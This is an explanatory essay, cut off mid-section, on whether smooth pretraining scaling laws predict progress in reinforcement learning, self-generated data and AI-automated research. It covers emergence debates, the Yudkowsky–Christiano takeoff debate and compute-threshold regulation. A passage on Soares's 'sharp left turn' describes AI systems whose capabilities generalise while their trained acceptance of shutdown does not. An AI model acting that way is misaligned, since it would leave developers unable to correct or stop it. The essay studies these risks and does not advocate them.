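# Does smooth progress in pretraining predict reinforcement learning and AI self-improvement?

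## What is smooth about pretraining, and what is not?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, the network predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an optimisation algorithm slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the tokens that actually follow more probable. Around 2020 researchers established that the prediction error falls along a regular curve as models, datasets and computing budgets grow, and that the curve from small models can be used to predict the error of larger ones. Some researchers therefore expect AI capability in general to grow predictably, while others think the pattern is specific to pretraining and may not hold elsewhere.

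"Elsewhere" refers to three processes. One is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use RL after pretraining, for instance to improve a model's mathematics or programming.

To train on self-generated data, a developer has a model write solutions, problems or ordinary text, usually discards the worst of it, and trains the same model or its successor on the rest.

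AI-automated research is a different kind of self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of human AI researchers. They propose ideas, write the code and run the experiments, and the findings are used to build the next generation of models. We call each of these processes, and pretraining itself, a regime when it is the main source of capability gains.

### The scaling law for loss

The loss falls regularly during pretraining. It is the model's average error on text that the developers kept out of training. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 8, which corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally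 likely tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves for their models.

Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens of text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss followed a power law in compute:

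L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how it is divided into tokens. The exponent is small, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) made little difference. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end but noted that one must come eventually, since no model can predict natural language perfectly. At the lower end, they found a visible lump where one-layer networks gave way to two-layer ones, and they left the one-layer networks out of the fit.

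Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later re-estimated the constants from data recovered from a published chart, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

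We can use those constants to calculate the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. If the developer splits the increase evenly, the model and the dataset each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.16. The table shows the results for a small model and a large one.

| Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
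| 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 1.817 | 0.239 | 0.233 | 2.290 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

For the small model, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 9.5%, close to the 11% that the 2020 law predicts. For the large model, it cuts the loss by 2.7%, and perplexity falls from 7.2 to 6.8. For both, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by about a third. The 2020 formula has no floor, and an 11% cut to the 70-billion-parameter model's loss would take it to 1.76, below the later formula's minimum. The two studies used different text, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, two smooth curves can roughly agree over the range where researchers have data and diverge beyond it.

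They also led to different decisions. According to the 2020 results, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier study's use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan for how the size of the adjustments shrinks during training) for runs of every length. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. So the large models of the time had followed a smooth law, but their loss was still well above the lowest their budgets allowed.

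The corrected law also had errors. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting procedure in the 2022 paper had stopped too early, and that rounding had further distorted the constants it produced. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla itself had used 20.

A harder test of a loss formula is to fit it to small runs and forecast the large ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tried this with the original 2022 data. The standard formula fit the complete dataset well, but when they fitted it only to the low-compute runs and forecast runs with up to 50 times more compute, the forecasts got worse as the gap widened. Their own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model sees per update, did better across gaps of up to 1,000 times, on models of up to 2 billion parameters.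 Loss therefore seems forecastable over long ranges, but a formula's good fit to past runs is weak evidence that it will forecast larger runs well. There is also no settled theory for choosing between formulas. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that it remains unclear why this kind of loss follows a power law at all.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the training run began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training set. It fitted a power law plus a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to small models trained by the same method, which OpenAI says used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4.

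The company also forecast a measure of ability, the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The pass rate is the share of single attempts that succeed. The rule was again a power law, this time in the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−average(log pass rate) = α · C^−k

A model that solved every problem on every attempt would score zero on the left-hand side, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces the score by the same factor. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished.

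The coding forecast was narrower than the loss forecast. The method takes the logarithm of the solve rate, which is undefined at zero, so it works only on problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of tries. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group. Performance on an individual problem could get worse with scale. OpenAI therefore predicted an average over problems that much smaller models could already sometimes solve, and the method can't forecast an ability that the small models lack entirely.

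The report also describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating the trend would have given a wrong prediction. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends the pass-rate rule from one attempt per problem to many, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With few attempts, the fitted curve levels off below a perfect score. By about 100 attempts, this plateau has practically vanished, and the exponent on compute has risen from 0.12 to 0.38. How fast models appear to improve therefore depends partly on how many attempts they are allowed.

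### Sudden abilities and harsh metrics

Some test scores rose abruptly while loss fell smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOP.

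The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design and several times more compute, so GPT-3's developers had been wrong to suspect the design.

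In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from the scoring. Suppose a task needs a ten-token answer and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are roughly independent, its expected score is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The weakest of these models would most likely get zero on a 100-question test and appear unable to do the task. But the average number of wrong tokens falls linearly as p rises, from 5 to 3 to 1.

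They tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, instead of by all-or-nothing accuracy, the jump disappeared. When they kept all-or-nothing accuracy but used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of them appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading, which both give full credit or none.

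This explains many of the published jumps, but it does not solve the forecasting problem. Wei and colleagues had already checked six of the BIG-Bench tasks with sudden jumps and found that the loss on the correct answers improved while accuracy was still flat. They pointed out that this did not reveal the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply. People also often care about the harsh metric, since a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability that jumps under a pass-or-fail score but climbs steadily under a finer one should still count as emergent.

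Some jumps also remain when performance is measured with a continuous metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, to test models throughout training. They measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the models' probabilities. On all three, performance started to improve only once pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. This usefully links the ability to pretraining loss, which changes smoothly, but researchers can find the threshold only by watching models cross it.

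*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a cleaner counterexample, using an artificial retrieval task. A transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve the task at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, and no choice of metric removes that limit. The lump in the 2020 loss curve also occurred where the number of layers changed. Because the task is artificial, it doesn't show whether many real abilities depend on depth in this way.

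### Forecasting 66 tasks

By 2026, the debate had shifted from a few striking graphs to large collections of tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 tests of language models. Some scores rose steadily with scale, some plateaued, and some got worse. Researchers usually forecast such scores by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve from average loss to accuracy, but no single S-curve can fit all three patterns.

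Their alternative is a small neural network trained on the histories of other models' training runs. Its inputs are a new model's scores over the first 20% of a run and the model's error on individual tokens, and it forecasts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the logistic curves the true future loss. Knowing the loss exactly helped very little on MMLU, where the logistic curves missed by 3.6 points on average and always guessing the mean score from the training data missed by 3.9.

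About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a flexible predictor that uses the history of scores, and the rest came from token-by-token errors. Adding the average loss, the quantity in all the scaling laws above, did not improve on the score history alone. This is fairly direct evidence that smooth loss and forecastable ability are separate.

The result has limits as a forecast. It extrapolates from the first 20% of a run to its end, a fivefold increase in compute, while OpenAI's extrapolation covered a thousandfold or more. The models were all open and had at most 12 billion parameters. The tests were all classification tasks and included no writing or programming.

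Scores look more orderly if we consider only the best ones reached with a given amount of pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected about 7,000 models. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after post-training (all training after pretraining, including RL). This score follows an S-curve as compute increases. The scores of raw pretrained models were much less regular, and models with more compute often scored below those with less.

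Zhang and colleagues fitted a boundary to one period's models to estimate the benchmark scores attainable with a given amount of compute, then checked it against the next period's models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended share. In competition mathematics, the boundary kept moving up, as newer models beat the scores that the earlier fit had marked as attainable with the same compute. These comparisons used only the range of compute that both periods shared, so they show how stable the relation is over time but do not test extrapolation to larger models.

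### Three separate properties

Much of the disagreement about this record comes from treating smooth, predictable and gradual progress as the same thing. Progress is smooth if it has no jumps, predictable if someone could have forecast it from earlier data, and gradual if it is slow enough for people to react.

The loss data behind Chinchilla are smooth, but the standard formula could not predict the larger runs well from the smaller ones. In the retrieval problem, success comes abruptly when the last necessary layer is added, but someone who has worked out the minimum depth can predict which networks will fail.

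A scaling law relates loss to compute, so it doesn't determine whether progress is gradual over time. In the worked example, ten times the compute lowers the small model's loss from 2.53 to 2.29, whether its developer takes five years or five weeks to get that compute. GPT-4's loss lay on a smooth curve and OpenAI predicted it accurately, but scores on a simulated bar exam jumped from around the bottom 10% of test takers with GPT-3.5 to around the top 10% with GPT-4, the next model in the series.

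## Why might that smoothness not carry over?

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs, so it is natural to expect similar forecasts for whatever developers build next. The argument against this runs as follows:

1. The quantity that has fallen smoothly is next-token loss. Test scores have been less regular, partly because of how researchers score them.
2. Later gains will increasingly come from RL, self-generated data and automated research, which lack the features of pretraining that make its loss smooth.
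3. So the pretraining record is weak evidence about how those processes will go.

Progress may still be smooth even if this argument is right, but anyone who expects that needs other reasons. The second premise is also harder to establish than it looks, because the power law in loss has no settled explanation, and without one we can't be sure which features of pretraining produce it. Four candidates seem plausible: a fixed body of data, a learning signal at every token, averaging over very many skills, and no feedback from the model's output into its own training.

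### Four features of pretraining

A developer collects the text for pretraining before the run starts, and the model's behavior doesn't change it. Small and large models therefore face the same task, and their losses can be plotted on one curve. In RL, the model trains on its own attempts, which change as it improves. A problem may be too hard at first, then useful, then too easy, so the developer has to keep finding new problems, and the results depend partly on which ones the developer finds.

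Pretraining also gives the model a signal at every token, which for Chinchilla meant 1.4 trillion errors to learn from. Even bad predictions are informative. If the model raises the probability of the correct token from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, its loss on that token falls by ln 2, or 0.69. In the simplest form of RL, a program checks only the final answer, so the model gets one pass or fail for thousands of tokens of work. Suppose the model tries a problem 100 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it each time. The chance of even one success is about 1%, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. If the chance on each try is 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success rises to 63%. A model can therefore learn almost nothing from a problem for a long time and then start learning quickly.

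Averaging over many skills can also make progress look smooth. Pretraining loss covers everything in the text, from spelling and French grammar to chess notation and tax law. Suppose a model acquires 10,000 equally important skills, each abruptly but at scattered points as compute increases. Each skill contributes a ten-thousandth of the total improvement, so the average looks smooth. With only ten skills, the same process would produce steps of 10%. An RL run on a single game, or on competition mathematics, averages over far fewer skills than pretraining does.

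Finally, the quality of pretraining text does not depend on the quality of the model, except for AI-written text on the web. In the other regimes, a better model makes better attempts, writes better training text or does better research, and each of these improves the model further. Mistakes can build up in the same way.

| Feature of pretraining | RL | Self-generated data | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
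| Fixed body of data | Absent: the attempts change as the model improves | Absent: each model writes new data | Absent: each generation tries new ideas |
| Signal at every token | Usually absent: one score per attempt | Present if the model learns to predict the text it kept | Absent: one result per experiment |
| Averaging over very many skills | Partial: depends on the range of tasks | Partial: depends on what the model writes and the developer keeps | Partial: many small findings, but a single one can matter a lot |
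| No feedback from output into training | Absent: feedback within a run | Absent: feedback from round to round | Absent: feedback from one generation of models to the next |

Developers can make the reinforcement learning signal denser by scoring the intermediate steps of an attempt as well as the final answer. They can also restore some of the averaging by training on a wider range of tasks. So the table describes typical practice rather than fixed properties of each regime.

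Automated research is a special case because it still uses pretraining. Each model that automated researchers design may have its own smooth loss curve. But their job is to find methods with better curves, and one method's smooth curve doesn't predict how often they will find a better method.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes

The argument has appeared in several versions, though none is quite the same as the one above. The closest came from Eliezer Yudkowsky in a September 2021 debate with Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Christiano formerly led alignment research at OpenAI. They debated Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. MIRI (2021) posted the transcript that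 November.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky allowed that AI might become general somewhat more gradually than humans did, as long as the whole system was a large stack of transformers. But he added that "matters are different if we're talking about Mu Zero instead of GPT-3". MuZero is a DeepMind RL system that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games. Yudkowsky was distinguishing RL from pretraining, but he did not develop the point.

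Yudkowsky spent more time on the step from technology to ability. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain "technology" that humans have but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world, so a small change in design can make a very large difference to what a mind can do. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear physics. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a chain reaction leads to. Over 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold if the factor is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001.

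The example illustrates well what feedback can do, since a 0.2% change in the input separates a reaction that dies out from one that explodes. It is weaker as an argument against prediction, because a physicist who has measured the factor can forecast both outcomes. Feedback most directly threatens gradual progress, along with forecasts by people who extrapolate the output without knowing the factor.

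Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI systems start to work very well in domains far from their training. Like Yudkowsky, he argued from human evolution. He wrote that on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, the capabilities of the animal kingdom were "sharply kinked by this new species". In a footnote, Soares said recursive self-improvement (an AI redesigning itself again and again) was one way the turn could happen, but not what he meant by the term. Humans outdid other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

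Soares's main concern was alignment, meaning whether an AI pursues the goals its developers intended. He imagined a company that trains its systems to accept shutdown and answer moral questions well, and then concludes that alignment was easy. After the left turn, the systems' abilities carry over to new domains but their good behaviour does not. This could happen even if loss fell exactly as forecast, because a model could still become able to do things that nobody had trained it to do. His argument therefore concerns the link between loss and ability, in pretraining as much as in RL.

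Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, has argued for a more complete break. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) predicted that language models would never reach superintelligence, with or without RL, but that a different learning algorithm would. Byrnes called today's curves of performance against compute "just irrelevant, from my perspective". He guessed that the new kind of AI could be trained on something like one gaming graphics card. Going from a seemingly irrelevant version to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, put the same gap at millions of person-years. His main evidence is the human brain, which has a design simple enough to fit in the genome yet learned to build rockets.

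Byrnes pointed to a chart in Kaplan's 2020 study as evidence that curves differ between algorithms. In it, transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, follow separate lines. The curves do differ, but Christiano had estimated in 2021 that an LSTM with up-to-date fixes would lag behind a transformer by a factor of about three, which is small next to the jump that Byrnes expects. Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about what more recent designs imply. One observed that several of them match the transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the shared limit might come from the overall approach, in which case a different approach could escape it. We can't tell from the existing curves who is right, because they all come from the same approach.

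Readers also discussed whether imitating human text limits a model to what humans already know. One asked whether RL might get past that limit, since feedback from proof checkers, the economy and nature can be used to reward correct answers that no human knew in advance. If so, the most important gains would come after pretraining trends had stopped predicting progress.

Byrnes expected language models to help researchers find the new algorithm only in the way earlier software tools have helped them. If the models instead found it largely by themselves, the break he describes would be part of automated research. He argued that even a simple idea can take a long time to find, and gave the example of causal inference, the study of how to work out what causes what. It confused researchers for decades, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a clear framework.

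### Christiano's case for continuity

The most important reply is that the case for smooth progress has always rested on more than pretraining. A week after the first debate, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra (then an AI forecasting researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy) returned to the subject. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and nearly every other technology. Early versions work badly, people invest more as the product becomes useful, and the easy improvements run out. Each remaining improvement is small compared with the total, so progress becomes more regular.

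He thought that in deep learning the "law of large numbers is doing its thing". This argument also relies on averaging, but over many separate innovations instead of many skills within one model. It could therefore apply to RL and automated research even if nothing about next-token prediction does.

Christiano's version of continuity allows change that is smooth and perhaps predictable but still very fast. He argued in Yudkowsky and Christiano that if an AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have got there first. He expected AI output to double about once a year until AI took over the research, then in six months, then in three.

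Christiano also named conditions under which he would expect a jump, mainly when a neglected field suddenly attracts serious effort. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing RL system. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year in Elo, a rating of playing strength, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for better hardware and flaws in the ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead. He attributed the size of the jump to how few people had worked on Go before, and agreed that if AI's work on improving AI went like AlphaZero, it "would happen extremely fast".

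That concession matters for RL on language models because a method that goes from a small share of a developer's compute to a large one within a year or two meets Christiano's condition for a jump, even in an industry that spends heavily overall. Yudkowsky made a similar objection, noting that the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor came from small projects within much larger fields, where most of the money went elsewhere.

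Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether loss curves would look distinctive once a model reached what Yudkowsky called the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked whether the invention of the transformer had made such curves jump, and Christiano thought it hadn't by much. Yudkowsky then said that it wouldn't refute his view if the crucial technology showed no big jump on existing tasks but scaled much faster on tasks that few people were measuring. On this account, smooth loss is compatible with both positions, so it can't count for much against either.

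Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one forecast on which they disagreed. Both thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, but Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, that shifts the odds towards Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two, which is modest support.

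### How rare are large jumps?

If pretraining is a poor guide to reinforcement learning and self-improvement, we could look to the history of technology instead. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) does this. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and it measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By this measure, computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007.

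Discontinuities equal to more than about ten years of progress at the earlier rate appear to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, though it had not finished its search. It excluded trivial cases in which a new product takes some quantity from zero to one. The small count suggests that a jump of this size needs a specific explanation, but estimating its probability would also require knowing how many technologies the group examined.

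AI Impacts considered several such explanations and found none convincing, but treated the question as open. It thought the comparison with apes was weak because evolution was not selecting for what humans turned out to be good at. It also noted that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate, though it said a quantitative model predicting very fast growth could change its mind. It would expect more jumps in AI if AlphaZero's lead proved large on a measure that people had already worked hard to improve. Christiano's estimate of ten years would make the lead large, but his explanation, that few people had worked on Go, suggests that people had not yet worked hard on that measure.

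The historical record is a count of jumps, but a feedback loop may speed up progress without producing one. The rate of progress could double and then double again, with each step only slightly ahead of the last. AI Impacts acknowledged that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it could look much like one to the people living through it. The low base rate of jumps is therefore decent evidence against a sudden leap, but much weaker evidence against a lasting change in the rate of progress.

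If smooth pretraining curves turn out to be irrelevant, we lose a reason to expect smooth progress, but that alone doesn't give us a reason to expect jumps. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a large jump, and lowers this to 4% after seeing years of smooth pretraining curves. If they then learn that the curves are irrelevant, they should return to 10%. To go higher, they would need evidence about RL, self-generated data or automated research.

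### Safety margins and compute thresholds

The answer matters in practice because developers rely on tests to warn them of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A test result applies only to the model tested. To draw conclusions about the next few months, a developer has to assume that models won't change much before the next test, and usually leaves a safety margin to allow for some change.

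Suppose that ability rises by 12 points a year on some scale, and that a model tests 6 points below the level its developer considers dangerous. At that rate, models will reach the dangerous level in six months. If the developer tests every four months, models will still be 2 points short at the next test. But if the rate doubles to 24 points a year just after the first test, models will reach the dangerous level in three months, a month before the next test. If the ability arrives within a single training run, the 6-point margin gives no warning, because the last model tested was below the dangerous level and the next one is above it.

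If the slope doubles, testing more often solves the problem, provided that someone notices the change. It helps with a jump inside a training run only if the developer tests the model during the run. A developer could also measure the margin in compute and test again whenever training compute has, say, quadrupled. That works well if ability depends on compute in a stable way, as loss does in pretraining. It fails if a new training method produces much more ability from the same compute.

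*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) found that nearly every major regulation of advanced AI, in force or in draft, made a similar assumption, treating pretraining scale as the main source of capability. The European Union's AI Act presumed that a model posed "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26. Such thresholds made sense for pretraining because large runs need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so regulators could see who was preparing one, and scaling laws gave them a rough idea of what it would produce.

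The amount of compute used in training may not reflect how much RL has improved a model. If a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 10% more compute for RL, the total is 8.8 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold however much the model has improved. Byrnes's scenario would be worse for regulators, since he expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train the new kind of AI, and he considers monitoring large data centres only marginally useful. Caputo explains that European law also lets the European Commission classify a model by what it can do. But that requires someone to test the model in time.

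## How predictable is reinforcement learning in games and simulated worlds?

Researchers used RL to train game-playing programs long before they applied it to language models. Those programs usually start from random play, without pretraining on text, so they show how smoothly RL progresses by itself. The first scaling studies measured playing strength in board games. Later ones used single-player video games scored by points, where progress is harder to measure.

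### Playing strength in board games

The usual scale for playing strength is Elo, which chess organisations use to rate human players. The gap between two ratings gives the expected score of player A against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under the Elo system, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A 200-point lead raises a player's expected score to 76%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so researchers can set zero anywhere. Elo also assumes that players can be ranked in a single order of strength. In rock-paper-scissors, where every choice beats one rival and loses to another, the ratings wouldn't predict which choice wins.

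Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Like AlphaZero, the networks learned only by playing against themselves. On each board size, strength stayed at the level of random play until compute reached a threshold, then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute until play was perfect. Within that rising range, a network with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Curves from small boards accurately predicted the curves for larger ones. Jones looked for spikes in performance, which might mean that a network had discovered some key insight, but found none. He warned that the absence of spikes could be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

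Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar lines in Connect Four and Pentago. They expressed them as a power law by defining a player's strength γ through Elo = 400 · log₁₀ γ. In both games, strength grew with compute as:

γ ∝ C^0.55

Ten times the compute added 220 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 78% against the weaker network. The trend held until the networks played almost perfectly.

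In pretraining, loss improves more smoothly than test scores. Neumann and Gros found the reverse in Connect Four. Playing strength kept growing with network size, but the networks' error in predicting the winner barely changed, falling slightly and then rising. They measured this error on positions that a perfect solver had labelled.

Unlike pretrained models, these programs had no fixed dataset, and every improvement changed the games they trained on next. Smooth progress therefore doesn't require training data that is fixed or independent of the model's skill. But like pretraining, AlphaZero's method provides a dense signal, because at every position the network learns to imitate the move choices of a look-ahead search and to predict the final result.

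Progress in a single board game may also look smooth because it averages over many separate things to learn. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position came up in Connect Four and Pentago. The frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies do in a language, so the hundredth most common position occurred about a hundredth as often as the most common one. The networks learned common positions best, and larger networks were more accurate. When they changed how random the play was, which changed how often different positions came up, the slope of playing strength against network size changed too.

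In Checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds, strength rose steadily with network size and then abruptly began to fall. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have wrongly predicted further gains. Perfect play can't explain the reversal in Oware, because networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings. In both games, players remove pieces until few are left, so many games finish in the same small set of positions. The largest Oware networks became better at these endings and worse at openings, although openings matter more and a simple search can handle the endings. The largest network had learned the openings earlier in training and then partly forgotten them. Neumann and Gros suspect that the training targets for openings kept shifting while those for endings stayed fixed, but they don't have a complete explanation.

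### Intrinsic performance

Many RL tasks have no opponent, so the natural measure is the return, the total reward an agent collects in one play-through. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) explained in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* why the average return need not rise smoothly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more skill to average 15 or 20. The game's scoring therefore makes the curve of average return steepen.

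They solved this by measuring performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same average return. Suppose an agent averages 12 points in StarPilot, and the most efficient model in its family needs 10^15 FLOP of training to reach that level. The agent's intrinsic performance is then 10^15 FLOP, even if its own training used ten times as much.

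On this measure, the best agents lie on a straight line by definition, so the straight line is not a discovery. The discovery was how intrinsic performance (I) depends on the number of parameters (N) and the number of steps the agent takes in the game (E):

I^−β = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

N_c, E_c and the exponents are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each game. The formula is structured like a pretraining law, with one penalty for a small model and another for too little experience. It fitted the shooting game, two other simple video games and a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, once Hilton and colleagues had left out the earliest part of training. The formula can help a developer choose a model size, but it can't forecast a return that no agent has yet reached, because finding out how much compute a return takes requires training an agent to reach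 it.

Hilton and colleagues found ordinary performance measures that could be used for forecasting in two games. In CoinRun, where an agent either gets the coin or doesn't, the ratio of failures to successes followed a power law. On the easy setting, this ratio fell by about 60% for each tenfold increase in intrinsic performance. In Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo could be used, except at the highest levels of play.

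A more flexible formula can sometimes extrapolate the raw scores as well. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) used a formula that allows for bends, and it accurately extended Hilton and colleagues' StarPilot learning curves beyond the points used to fit it. The paper also tested the formula on a simulated task in which learning starts suddenly. Even with all random noise removed, the formula could predict what came after a bend only if some of the fitted data lay close enough to the bend.

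### StarPilot and Craftax

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most demanding test so far. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), they made forecasts for single-player games, then trained the larger agents to check them. They used StarPilot and Craftax, an adventure game in which the agent fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. Software generates new versions of both games, and the researchers reserved 1,024 versions of each for testing.

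The researchers used these test versions to give each agent an Elo rating. Every agent played all 1,024 versions. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a version won that version, and a tie counted as half a win for both. The researchers then converted the win rates into ratings and set random play at zero.

The agents learned by an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. With no search to imitate, they had to learn from the rewards their own actions produced. In that respect, the forecasts were a harder test of RL than the board games.

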